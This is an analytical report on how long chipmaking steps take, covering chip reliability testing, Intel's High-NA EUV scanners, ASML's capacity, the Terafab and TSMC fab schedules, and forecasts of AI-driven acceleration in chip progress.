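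**Using chips while the tests run** could put a new chip to work up to six weeks earlier. Trial production already saves some of this time, but a company that uses its own chips could save more by installing them in large numbers. A fleet of 100,000 would accumulate 18 million hours of real use in seven and a half days. The standard test represents the same number of hours, but only by assuming an activation energy. The company would know the chips' random failure rate within about a week. It would learn almost nothing about wear that takes years to appear, so it would still need to run the stress tests at the same time.

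The cost of more frequent failures depends on how often a training job has to save its work. A standard approximation, known as Young's formula, gives the share of computing time lost as

loss ≈ √(2C/M)

where C is the time needed to save and M is the average time between interruptions. With one minute to save and Meta's three hours between interruptions, the loss is about 10%. If untested chips doubled the number of interruptions, it would rise to nearly 15%. The extra 4.3% would cancel out a six-week head start after about 2.7 years. A company that replaced its chips after two years would still come out ahead, especially if computing time is worth more now than later. This estimate leaves out the time needed to restart after each failure, and it is probably too pessimistic about the chips, because many of Meta's interruptions had nothing to do with them.

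Larger clusters need more reliable chips. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a projection that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. By Young's formula, the job would lose 38% of its time if each checkpoint took a minute to save. The company would need to save checkpoints much faster before it could accept more failures.

The larger risk is a wear fault like Raptor Lake's that affects every chip at once. If the background tests or the fleet revealed it early enough, the company could lower the voltage across all its data centres in days and accept slower chips. If the chips were already too damaged, it would have to replace them. At about 27 working chips per wafer, replacing 100,000 large AI chips would take around 3,700 wafers. Even with a fix ready, an ordinary lot would take about 120 days to pass through the fab, and the new chips would then need packaging.

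## Building and installing a lithography machine: Intel's High-NA scanners

Replacing worn-out chips takes months even when every machine in the fab is ready. If a new node needs a machine that nobody has used in production, the chipmaker also has to wait for the supplier to build it. Intel has waited this way for High-NA EUV scanners, the newest lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV scanners. Intel adopted ordinary EUV late, after its 10 nm process, but it was the first to buy High-NA.

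NA stands for numerical aperture, which describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. A wider cone resolves finer detail. The narrowest line that a scanner can print in one exposure is

line width = k × wavelength ÷ NA

where k depends on the resist and on how the light strikes the mask. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Ordinary EUV scanners have an NA of 0.33 and can print lines 13 nm wide, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, so k is about 0.32. With the same k, an NA of 0.55 gives lines about 8 nm wide.

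A High-NA scanner can print some patterns in one exposure that would otherwise need two or three. But each exposure covers only 429 mm², half the usual area (Cutress, 2026, *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*), so an 800 mm² AI chip needs two exposures that join exactly.

### From order to test wafers

Intel ordered its first High-NA scanner in 2018, before ASML had built one, and ordered the later production model in January 2022. ASML shipped the first machine in parts at the end of 2023, and Data Center Dynamics dates its delivery to January 2024. According to Cutress, a High-NA scanner arrives in around 250 crates and takes several months to install. In April 2024 Intel announced that it had finished installing the 165-ton machine and started calibrating it. Cutress, who saw it that month, expected test wafers to take another few months.

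| Stage | Date | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Intel orders the first model, the EXE:5000 | 2018 | |
| ASML ships it in parts | end of 2023 | 5 to 6 years |
| Intel finishes installation and starts calibration | April 2024 | about 4 months |
| Test wafers | expected in mid-2024 | a few months |
| Intel accepts the production model, the EXE:5200B | December 2025 | about 18 months |
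| Intel's first products made partly with High-NA | July 2026 | 7 months |

Development took up most of the first wait. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that the High-NA programme had started more than ten years earlier (Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript*).

Installation was much shorter, taking roughly six months from delivery to test wafers for the first machine. Rapidus also took about six months from the arrival of its ordinary EUV scanner to its first lot, but it was installing other machines too, so the scanner may have been ready sooner.

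Some of the installation repeats earlier work, because ASML normally assembles and tests a scanner in its own factory, takes it apart, and puts it together again at the customer's fab. During the chip shortage of 2021–23, it shipped many scanners before finishing the factory tests and did the final tests at the fab. This gets a machine to the customer sooner, but a fault is harder to repair far from the factory.

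### What the tests measure

Tool qualification shows that an installed machine meets its specification and matches other machines of its type. It includes acceptance testing, the supplier's handover, in which the customer checks the machine's performance, accuracy and speed under conditions like those in a working fab, as van Gerven (2025) describes in *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*. The EXE:5200B processes 175 wafers an hour with an overlay, the error in placing one layer on top of another, of 0.7 nm, according to Killian (2025) in *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool*.

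Engineers align the optics by measuring how the mirrors distort the light, adjusting the mirrors' positions and measuring again. The range of heights at which the image stays sharp shrinks with the square of the NA, so it is about 2.8 times narrower on a High-NA scanner (0.55 NA) than on an ordinary one (0.33 NA). Focus errors that an ordinary scanner tolerates would blur the pattern on a High-NA one.

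In the scanner's light source, a laser turns droplets of molten tin into plasma, which gives off the EUV light. Engineers measure how much light reaches the wafer and whether it stays steady as the source ages. A weaker source slows the machine because each exposure must last longer.

Engineers check overlay, the alignment between two layers, by measuring the distance between marks printed in each at many places on the wafer. If each reading has a random error of 0.5 nm, averaging 100 readings reduces the error to 0.05 nm, and one wafer has room for far more than 100 marks. But to find out whether overlay drifts over a week of production, engineers have to run the machine for a week.

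Showing with 95% confidence that a machine adds no more than one particle per 1,000 wafers takes about 3,000 wafers with no added particles, by the rule from the section on inspection. Running that many takes 17 hours at full speed. Showing that the machine adds no more than one per 10,000 takes a week.

Every scanner distorts the pattern slightly differently. If a fab prints one layer on one machine and the next layer on another, engineers have to match the machines by adjusting them until their distortions agree. High-NA makes this harder because two of its exposures must line up with a single exposure from an ordinary scanner.

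Reliability can take the longest to measure. Engineers need to see about 25 breakdowns to know a machine's breakdown rate to within 20%. If the machine breaks down once every 200 hours on average, that takes 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months. Ten machines would produce the same evidence in three weeks, but the first buyer of a new model doesn't have ten. Tom's Hardware reported that 48 EUV scanners shipped in 2025 and later reported that 44 ordinary ones did, which suggests that only about four were High-NA.

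### From an accepted machine to a product

Intel began using High-NA scanners in volume production on 18A, a process it had designed for ordinary EUV scanners. It can still print the chosen layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors on either type of machine, so it can return to the older ones if something goes wrong while its engineers learn to use the new ones. Cutress reports that the High-NA layers yield as well as the ordinary ones. Evertiq's *Intel uses next-gen ASML tool to produce its laptop chips* (2026) quotes Intel's head of manufacturing as saying that being able to use either type also increases the output of the company's existing machines.

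ASML (2026) said in September that it and Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High-NA machines, including tests and research. Running continuously at 175 wafers an hour, one machine could process a million in about eight months. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reported that the machines were available for use nearly 90% of the time by October. The wafer count and availability figure are the suppliers' own claims. Laptop chips are also small enough not to need two exposures joined together.

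Intel plans to use High-NA on its next process, 14A. Van Gerven expected trial production in 2027, and Tom's Hardware puts High-NA's introduction on 14A in 2028, about four years after the first machine arrived. Intel spent this time on the machine and on process development, including the resists, masks and recipes that a finer pattern requires.

Other chipmakers waited, partly because of cost. Cutress cites an estimate that one High-NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as an ordinary one, so it saves money only if it replaces at least three ordinary exposures. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to start production with High-NA in 2028. TSMC had questioned the price but now plans to use the machines from 2030, according to Reuters' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*.

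### Why an ordinary scanner takes so long to arrive

Ordinary EUV scanners are already developed, but a chipmaker that wants another one still has to wait for a production slot. In July 2026, Sterling and Vifflin (2026) reported in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* that customers had booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027. A machine ordered in October 2026 would therefore arrive in 2028 at the earliest, after 15 to 27 months. With six months for installation, the time from order to first wafers would be roughly two to three years.

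The wait could be longer still, because ASML expects demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. It is asking for large down payments and holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 so that early customers can't take every slot (Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026)).

Money and priority can shorten one customer's wait, but as with hot lots, this pushes other customers back. To shorten the wait for everyone, ASML has to build more machines. It expects to ship about 65 ordinary EUV scanners in 2026 and aims for about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. According to StatementDog's call transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), it can increase output this much by making better use of its existing factories, without new cleanrooms. The first phase of a new plant in Eindhoven will not open until 2029.

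ASML could not expand production immediately, even with unlimited money. Suppose a scanner takes a year to build, counting from when work starts on its slowest parts. By Little's law, ASML then has about 65 machines in progress when it ships 65 a year, and would need about 110 to ship 110. Machines due before October 2027 would already be under construction in October 2026. This may be why Fouquet said that ASML was looking for further capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond".

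The mirrors show why some parts are slow. EUV light cannot pass through glass lenses, so scanners focus it with extremely smooth mirrors. An error of height e on a mirror's surface changes the light's path by 2e, because the light travels to the surface and back. With six mirrors and independent errors, the total path error is about 2e√6. A standard approximation for the brightness at the centre of a focused spot, as a fraction of the ideal, is

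brightness ≈ exp[−(2π × path error ÷ wavelength)²]

If e is 0.05 nm, less than an atom's width, the path error is 0.24 nm and the brightness is 99% of the ideal. If e is 0.5 nm, the brightness falls to 27%.

To reach this accuracy, the mirror maker polishes the surface, measures it, removes the high spots with an ion beam and measures again. If the error starts at 10 nm and each pass removes 70% of what remains, reaching 0.05 nm takes five passes. If better control raised that to 90%, it would take three. The maker would still have to remove material slowly and measure the surface after each pass.

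The mirror then needs a coating of several dozen pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about 7 nm thick, to reflect the light. An error in layer thickness, like the one in the X-ray mirror trial, could waste months of polishing.

Fouquet said in October that ASML's suppliers, including the mirror maker Zeiss, were not limiting its output. This can be true even if mirrors take longer to make than any other part, because Zeiss can polish many of them in parallel. That increases the number of scanners ASML can build each year but doesn't shorten the time needed for one mirror. Final assembly also takes months, and a single missing part can stop it (Jacobs, 2026, *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*).

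Etch and deposition machines have no optics of this kind, and several companies sell them. Before the pandemic, chipmakers typically waited about three to six months for one. In the shortage of 2021–22, many types of chipmaking equipment took a year or more to arrive, and the current boom may have lengthened waits again. Installation usually takes weeks to a few months. These rough industry figures suggest that a company expanding a fab would normally wait longest for its EUV scanners. A fab also buys dozens of etchers and deposition machines, so engineers can qualify several at once and compare them.

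### One more copy or a new model

A new model has to go through development before customers can order it. By early 2026 ASML had demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031, according to an automated summary in MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Tom's Hardware's roadmap lists a model with that speed for 2032–33. So a light source that already works in a laboratory may need five years or more to reach customers. ASML has to show that the source runs reliably, that the mirrors survive the stronger light, and that the wafer stage moves fast enough to use it.

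High-NA masks pose a similar problem. High-NA's smaller exposure area is awkward for large AI chips, and a mask twice as long would restore the full area. Intel has promoted larger masks for more than three years, and TSMC and Samsung are now working on them with ASML. Nieuws.nl's *ASML werkt met TSMC en Samsung aan productievere EUV* (2026) gives 2031 for a trial and 2033 for first use. Mask makers, handling-equipment makers and chipmakers all have to change their machines together, so a better scanner design alone would not bring those dates forward.

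The same delays would apply to an improvement that AI discovered. Suppose an AI system found a coating that raised each mirror's reflectivity from 67% to 68%. After ten reflections, about 16% more light would reach the wafer ((0.68/0.67)¹⁰ ≈ 1.16). ASML and Zeiss would first have to show that the coating lasts and build mirrors with it, and customers would then have to wait for the new machines.

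### Upgrades in the field

Some improvements can be installed on machines that customers already own. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML can upgrade its current ordinary scanner, the NXE:3800E, from 195 to 230 wafers an hour, or 18%. Upgrading 50 of these machines would add as much capacity as buying nine new ones, without waiting for ASML to build them. ASML (2026) said in July that many of its upgrades were based mainly on software and took little machine time. Its revenue from upgrades and servicing was on course to grow by about 50% that year.

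An upgrade can also shorten queues. If a scanner is busy 95% of the time and becomes 18% faster while printing the same number of wafers, its utilisation falls to about 81%, which removes most of the wait, as the section on Rapidus explained. The exposure itself would shorten only slightly, from nearly eight minutes to about six and a half for a lot of 25 wafers.

A software update can't give an ordinary scanner High-NA optics, so it doesn't help a node that needs finer lines. The extra speed from an upgrade increases a fab's output only if the etchers, deposition machines and other equipment can keep up.

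### Where AI could save time

AI could help most with the parts of installation that depend on diagnosis and calculation. It could use a measured distortion to work out which mirror to move, or match a new machine to existing ones with fewer test prints. It could also trace a loss of light-source power to a worn part before engineers opened the machine.

Suppose this kind of work takes two of the six months of installation and AI makes it ten times faster. Installation would then take about four months. If the order and build took two years, the total would fall from 30 months to about 28, or 6%. If the chipmaker didn't have to queue and the build took one year, the total would fall from 18 months to about 16, or 10%. The two-month share is a guess, but if it is right, even perfect diagnosis would save only two months.

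Better scheduling at ASML could save more. If a scanner spends 20 weeks in final assembly, four of them waiting for late parts, removing that wait would allow 25% more machines to pass through the same space. ASML's plan to build about 70% more scanners in two years without new cleanrooms suggests there is room for such gains. Better AI could help find them, though ASML is already looking.

Other steps would be much harder to shorten. AI can't cut a week-long stability test to a day, and it would still need measurements of a new machine before it could correct that machine. More machines would provide more data in parallel, but ASML would have to build them first.

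Jacobs notes that chipmakers also need enough cleanroom space and electric power before they can run the machines. ASML cited its customers' readiness as one reason for holding back orders for 2029 and 2030.

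## Building the factory: Terafab, and TSMC in Arizona and Kumamoto

A chipmaker can install machines only after it has a building with clean air, a steady floor and supplies of power, pure water and gases. Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are trying to build one unusually fast. Their project, Terafab, is meant to make processors for Tesla's robots and driverless taxis and for data centres that SpaceX wants to put in space. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," Musk said in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Money is less of a constraint for him than for most newcomers, but neither company has run a leading-edge fab before.

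### Terafab up to December 2026

Terafab consists of a small research fab near Austin, Texas, and a much larger factory in Grimes County. Tesla broke ground on the research fab in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV chipmaking tool* (2026). Intel joined the project that month, and the factory is due to use 14A, the process Intel is developing to follow 18A. SpaceX also reportedly ordered machines in April, four months before it named the Grimes County site.

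The companies unveiled the site and the first phase on 6 August. The finished campus would cover more than 100 million square feet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. The governor of Texas put the first phase at more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs (Fortune, 2026). Drone footage from mid-September showed workers digging foundations. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that the first phase was the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States in October.

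*SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reports that the county was still reviewing permits in early December. The filings list a construction period from 1 December 2026 to the end of 2028, and the project has also applied to run a concrete plant. Graves treats the December start as the ground-breaking, so the September work may have been early site preparation.

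The first phase is probably modest by industry standards. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* estimates that a 2 nm factory module making 20,000 wafers a month costs $25–35 billion. At that rate, $16.8 billion would pay for 10,000 to 13,000 wafers a month. A lower estimate, quoted by the semiconductor engineer damnang2 (2026), is $28 billion for 50,000 wafers a month, at which the same money would pay for 30,000. DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'ın Terafab projesinden 40 milyar dolarlık ASML siparişi* reports that Terafab has told suppliers it wants to reach a million wafers a month by 2032.

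### The order of work

Building a fab starts with permits for the building, its water use and its emissions. Contractors then level the ground, pour the foundation and put up the shell, which is the frame, walls and roof. Inside, they build the cleanroom, a hall where clean air flows down from filters in the ceiling and out through a perforated floor. They also install utilities such as electricity, ultra-pure water, process gases, vacuum pumps and exhaust treatment. When the machines arrive, fitters connect each one to the utilities, a job called hook-up. Engineers then carry out tool qualification, and the ramp begins.

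Some of these stages can overlap:

- Regulators can review some permits while contractors build. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, note that TSMC's contracts for the shell leave out equipment that emits pollutants. Air permits are mainly about that equipment, so a builder may be able to start the shell before it has them.
- The central utility plant usually stands in its own building, so a separate crew can work on it from the start.
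- Contractors can finish and seal off one end of the cleanroom, and let machines in there, while they are still building the other end.
- The owner can order machines before the building exists, as SpaceX did.

A fab can also start test wafers before all its machines are ready. But to be finished, a wafer needs at least one working machine of every type in its process flow, so one late delivery can delay the first finished wafer even if hundreds of other machines are running.

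Other stages have to happen in order. Workers can't get the cleanroom clean until it has a roof, and fitters can't connect a machine until its gas and water lines work.

### Musk's dates and SemiAnalysis's estimates

On a SpaceX earnings call in October 2026, Musk said he hoped for a working test chip from Austin in May or June 2027 and volume production at Grimes in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* quotes him as putting "big error bars" on the dates and calling them "insanely fast". SpaceX has also warned in a filing that it may not meet its Terafab goals on time, or at all, according to a news story reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki.

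The research firm SemiAnalysis expects both factories to take much longer. Its estimates, as Tom's Hardware reports them, lead to the dates below if work at Grimes began in September 2026:

| | SemiAnalysis | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Austin building finished | July 2027 (15 months) | |
| Austin ready for wafers | January 2028 (6 more) | working test chip in May or June 2027 |
| Grimes building finished | May 2028 (20 months) | |
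| Grimes equipped | October 2029 (17 more) | |
| Grimes in volume production | April 2030 (6 more) | July to December 2028 |

Tom's Hardware itself puts the end of construction in Austin in late 2027, a few months later than the 15 months imply.

Musk's date for the test chip is harder to believe. Terafab's first EUV scanner should arrive in mid-2027, and the examples in the previous section suggest that test wafers follow about six months after delivery. A chip that works in June 2027 would therefore have to come from older lithography machines, from wafers partly processed elsewhere, or from a scanner that arrives much sooner than reported. Musk thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) says it is unclear whether the mid-2027 delivery date already accounts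 for the speed-up.

Rapidus has already built a fab of this kind. It broke ground in September 2023, received its first EUV scanner 15 months later and started its first lot six months after that. SemiAnalysis expects the same intervals in Austin. Well over a year after its first lot, Rapidus was reportedly still struggling to make SRAM, which is the test chip Musk wants.

Musk's dates for Grimes leave 22 to 27 months for the building and the work that follows. If the building took the 20 months that SemiAnalysis expects, at most seven months would remain for work that SemiAnalysis thinks will take 23 months.

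The process has to be ready as well as the building. Intel plans to start trial production on 14A in the second half of 2027 and volume production a year later. On Musk's schedule, Terafab would start volume production at about the same time as Intel, with no mature recipe to copy. On SemiAnalysis's schedule, Intel would have had about a year and a half to find the faults that appear only in high volume by the time Terafab started.

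### Arizona and Kumamoto, month by month

TSMC has recently built fabs in the United States and Japan, a year apart. Its first Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips. The first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, belongs to a joint venture with Sony and other partners and makes much older 28 nm and 16 nm chips. TSMC's announcements give these dates:

| | Arizona | Kumamoto |
|---|---|---|
| Project announced | May 2020 | November 2021 |
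| Construction began | April 2021 | April 2022 |
| First machines arrived | December 2022 (month 20) | October 2023 (month 18) |
| Volume production began | late 2024 (about month 43) | December 2024 (month 32) |

Patel and colleagues date high-volume production at Kumamoto to 2025, so the start there may have been gradual. By TSMC's own dates, Arizona took about 11 months longer than Kumamoto. Nine of those months came after the first machines arrived, during installation and the start of production, so the two shells went up at similar speeds.

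Slow permits can't explain much of a delay that late in the project. Patel and colleagues say that permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where the government sets time limits for certain approvals. Slower permits may help explain why construction began 11 months after the announcement in Arizona but five months after it in Kumamoto, though TSMC also had to choose a site and negotiate subsidies.

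A labour shortage fits the timing of the Arizona delay better. In July 2023, when the shell was up and machines were arriving, TSMC said that Arizona had too few workers with the skills to install specialised equipment, and postponed production from 2024 to 2025. Production ultimately started in the last quarter of 2024. Builders in Kumamoto worked around the clock, which damnang2 says is hard to sustain under American labour rules.

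Suppliers were also farther away. Cliff Hou, a TSMC executive, has said that in Taiwan the company can get anything it needs within an hour. Patel and colleagues report that most suppliers of its raw materials have no plant in Arizona. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on the gas company Linde in Arizona, where an outage sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars.

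TSMC also had to bring its way of building to Arizona. Most chipmakers hire one contractor to design, buy and build everything, but TSMC puts each part of the job out to tender separately and manages the contractors itself. This saves time when the contractors already know what TSMC wants. In Arizona it hired three Taiwanese firms and two American ones. The Taiwanese firms knew TSMC's method but had to use it under different rules and with many new workers.

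The Arizona fab was also harder to bring into production than the Kumamoto one, because a 4 nm process has many more steps than a 28 nm one and needs EUV scanners. TSMC's main 5 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, used an equally difficult process, but it started volume production about 27 months after TSMC broke ground in January 2018. Arizona took 16 months longer than Tainan, so the extra time came mostly from the location and TSMC's inexperience there.

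### How long fabs usually take

John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for several hundred fabs built between 1990 and 2020. Exyte, a firm that has built about 300 fabs, estimates the time to build a large advanced one, as damnang2 reports. In months, their figures and TSMC's own are:

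| | Taiwan | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average new fab, 1990–2020 (VerWey) | 22 | 19 | 24 |
| Average new fab, 2010–2020 (VerWey) | | | 30 |
| Large advanced fab (Exyte) | 19 | | 38 |
| TSMC's recent fabs | 27 | 32 | 43 |

Exyte's figures probably leave out the ramp, so they are not directly comparable with the others. VerWey's averages include many small, simple fabs and are useful mainly as history. They show a gap of only two months between Taiwan and the United States over the whole period, against 19 months in Exyte's estimate. American fabs took about 22 months on average in the 1990s, so much of the American disadvantage is recent. The United States built far fewer fabs in the 2010s than in the 1990s, so its builders had less practice. Exyte's chief technology officer, Herbert Blaschitz, has said that workers in Taiwan know fabs so well that they can build them without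 detailed drawings.

TSMC, an experienced fab builder, has a less hurried plan for a possible site in Texas, one county away from Terafab. According to its application for tax breaks, construction would begin in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031, with most of the spending on machines in 2030. The filing isn't binding, and a company has little reason to promise early dates in a tax application. Still, Musk hopes to finish Terafab in about half the time, with the same local workforce.

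### Shells built ahead and cleanrooms reused

A company that expects to need more capacity can build the shell early and buy the machines later, an approach Intel adopted in 2021. The building is cheaper than the machines and ages much more slowly. In TSMC's Texas plan, buildings and other property cost $8.6 billion and machines $14 billion. At an 8% annual cost of capital, an empty $8.6 billion building costs about $690 million a year, but the owner can skip most of the construction time once demand appears. With a shell already in place, the 43 months SemiAnalysis gives for Grimes would fall to 23.

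The risk is that demand never appears. Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, stood largely empty for lack of customers, according to damnang2, until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for chips made there. The empty building was a costly mistake for Samsung, but it gave Tesla capacity in Texas that Tesla could not have built itself by then.

Machines can also arrive before the building is ready. Tom's Hardware expects Terafab's first scanner to wait several months for the Austin building. If the scanner cost $250 million, six months of waiting at 8% a year would cost about $10 million in financing. That is little for a project of this size, and far less than the cost of a building waiting for its scanner. But another chipmaker could have used the delivery slot. ASML is cutting scanner build time from 22 weeks to 15 or 16 (The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*),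 and Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says* reports that ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028 already allow for Terafab.

A chipmaker can also take over a cleanroom that another company no longer needs. In January 2026 the memory maker Micron agreed to buy a fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, from Powerchip for $1.8 billion, and expected substantial output from the second half of 2027. That is roughly a year and a half to two years after the agreement, in a building that already had clean air and utilities. In 2024 TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan to use for chip packaging, which tolerates dirtier air than wafer processing.

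Old cleanrooms suit new processes less well. An EUV scanner needs a high ceiling with a crane, a strong floor with very little vibration, and far more power and cooling than older machines, so a chipmaker may have to rebuild much of an old fab to use one. There are also few spare buildings. Musk's companies could use existing cleanrooms more simply by buying wafers from their owners. DonanımHaber, citing The Information, reports that Tesla may have Intel make its chips if Terafab is late.

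### What AI could shorten

Most of the work in building a fab is manual. Exyte estimates that a large advanced fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour. At 170 hours per person per month, 35 million hours takes an average of about 5,400 people over 38 months, or about 10,800 over 19 months. Robots could supply some of that labour and work at night, which would help most where skilled fitters are scarce. General-purpose construction robots would first have to learn to weld and test ultra-clean pipes in tight spaces, and no builder has shown robots doing this at the scale of a fab.

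Planning software could help sooner. It could find pipes that clash before anyone installs them, change the order of work when a delivery is late, and give inexperienced crews the detailed instructions that Taiwanese crews don't need. AI could also prepare permit applications in days, but regulators would still take time to review them, and laws often fix the length of public consultations. Waiving permits would save time only when construction is waiting for them. At Grimes, workers were apparently digging foundations while the county still had applications to review.

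A large fab takes about 600,000 cubic metres of concrete. A plant that makes 100 cubic metres an hour would need 250 days of non-stop work to produce that much, and three plants would need 83. Engineers usually specify the strength concrete must reach after 28 days. It often has about two-thirds of that strength after a week, which is enough for some of the next work to start. Special mixtures harden faster, but they also give off heat faster, which can crack a thick foundation. If five pours had to follow one another with a week's wait after each, the waits would add only five weeks. The concrete therefore takes at least a few months, even with better planning.

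**Cleaning.** Filters clear dust from the air quickly. If a cleanroom starts with a billion particles per cubic metre and its filters replace the air 300 times an hour, the count falls to ten after about 18 air changes, or less than four minutes. The rest of the cleaning is slower because walls, cables, tools and people keep releasing particles. Crews wipe down surfaces repeatedly and test the filters for leaks. They also flush the gas and water lines until the contents are pure, which can take weeks because moisture clings to the inside of the gas pipes.

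Musk thinks the industry builds cleanrooms wrongly. In a January 2026 interview he bet that Tesla could build a 2 nm fab where people could smoke cigars, because the wafers would stay in sealed containers. As damnang2 points out, fabs already carry wafers in sealed boxes, and the wafers are at risk when a machine takes them out. Lin (2026), in *From TSMC's Gigafab Ecosystem to the Tesla Terafab Vision*, adds that process gases must be free of contaminants at the level of parts per billion and that floors must be almost free of vibration at 2 nm, and sealed boxes provide neither. Many modern fabs already allow the air in the hall to be less clean than the air inside the machines' loading areas, so the standard might be relaxed further, but not enough to remove a stage of construction.

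**Hook-up.** A fab with 2,000 machines and about 50 connections per machine has about 100,000 connections. Suppose each connection takes two fitters two days, or 32 hours of labour, including the leak test. 1,000 fitters would finish the 3.2 million hours of work in about 19 months, and 3,000 would finish in a little over six. If all 3,000 worked at once in a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres, there would be 13 square metres per fitter, including the space taken up by machines and other workers. Working in three shifts would avoid most of the crowding, as would robots that could work at night. Factories can also build sections of pipe in advance, so that fitters make fewer joints on site.

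These estimates suggest how fast a fab could go up if nearly everything went well:

| Stage | SemiAnalysis's estimate for Grimes | Fast case | What limits the fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, cleanroom and utilities | 20 months | 12–15 months | concrete, the order of assembly, cleaning |
| Equipment | 17 months | 8–10 months | deliveries, hook-up, tool qualification |
| Ramp | 6 months | 4–6 months | wafer time |

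The fast case for the shell is based on Rapidus's 15 months, and the fast cases for the other two stages are rough judgements. Done one after another, the fast stages take 24 to 31 months. Overlapping them by four months would cut this to 20 to 27 months, about half of SemiAnalysis's 43. Musk's dates allow 22 to 27 months, so they are physically possible, but a company that has never built a fab would have to match TSMC's speed in Tainan with a newer process. Volume production in 2029 or 2030 is much more likely.

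The ramp has the least room for improvement of any stage because its pace depends on how long wafers take to process. If the first hot lot shows a fault, engineers have to run a second one with the fix, and the two lots together take about 100 days in the fab even if AI finds the cause immediately. An ordinary lot started after the fix is proven would take about another 120 days.

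## Forecasts of AI-driven chip progress and the delays they assume

Musk's schedule requires one company to build a factory in about half the usual time. Some forecasters think AI could speed up the whole chip industry by far more than that. Better AI would design better chips, which would run more and better AI, and each round would take less time than the last.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how long each part of this process will take. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI itself.

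### Three feedback loops

In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms and better data, which produce better AI. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. Improving an existing model takes much less time.

In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. The resulting chips do more computing, so AI companies can train better models and run more copies of them. Fabs need months to adopt a new technology and many months to make a large stock of new chips.

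In the chip-production loop, robots mine the materials, build the fabs and run them. More fabs make more chips, which help to design better robots. The delay in this loop is the time it takes to build a fab, which is years according to the paper.

The paper also estimates the chance that each loop would accelerate by itself and how far it could go, measured in factors of ten of effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

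| Loop | Delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months, or less for improving an existing model | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | months to adopt, many months to print | about 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | years | about 80% | about 5, using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first. Chip research would come later, partly because specialists pass on much of their knowledge in person and partly because hardware experiments must be done physically. Chip production would come last because it needs capable robots.

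### The 65% chance and the six orders of magnitude

The 65% comes from a companion note by the same three authors, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). The figure depends on r, the number of times chip performance doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that research labour grows in step with chip performance. If r is 1, doubling the total effort also doubles the labour. The next doubling of effort needs twice as much work, but there is twice as much labour to do it, so it takes as long as the last one. If r is 2, the labour quadruples and the next doubling takes half as long. Progress therefore accelerates whenever r is above 1.

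Historical data suggest an r of about 5 for all spending on hardware research. The authors assume that human thought makes up 60% of that spending, which lowers r to about 3. They double it to 6 because better chips allow better models as well as more of them. They cut it to about 4 because easy discoveries run out, and lower it again, by an unstated amount, because experts say current chip technology is nearing its limits. They still consider r "comfortably above 1". They describe the note as rough. The 65% leaves out delays from regulation and other human obstacles.

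If nothing else limits progress, an r of 4 means that each doubling of effort multiplies the labour by 16, so the next doubling takes an eighth as long. If the first took four years, the second would take six months, the third about three weeks and the fourth about three days. Processing a wafer would take longer than three days even if Rapidus met its fastest target. Davidson and colleagues don't predict such short doublings, because they treat the delays separately. But the 65% is only a judgement about the returns to research effort, and gives little indication of how soon the acceleration would arrive.

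The 60% adjustment is also based on spending rather than time. Laboratories and test wafers can account for 40% of a research budget and still take up most of the project's time. In the learning cycle described in the opening section, wafer time took up two-thirds of the total.

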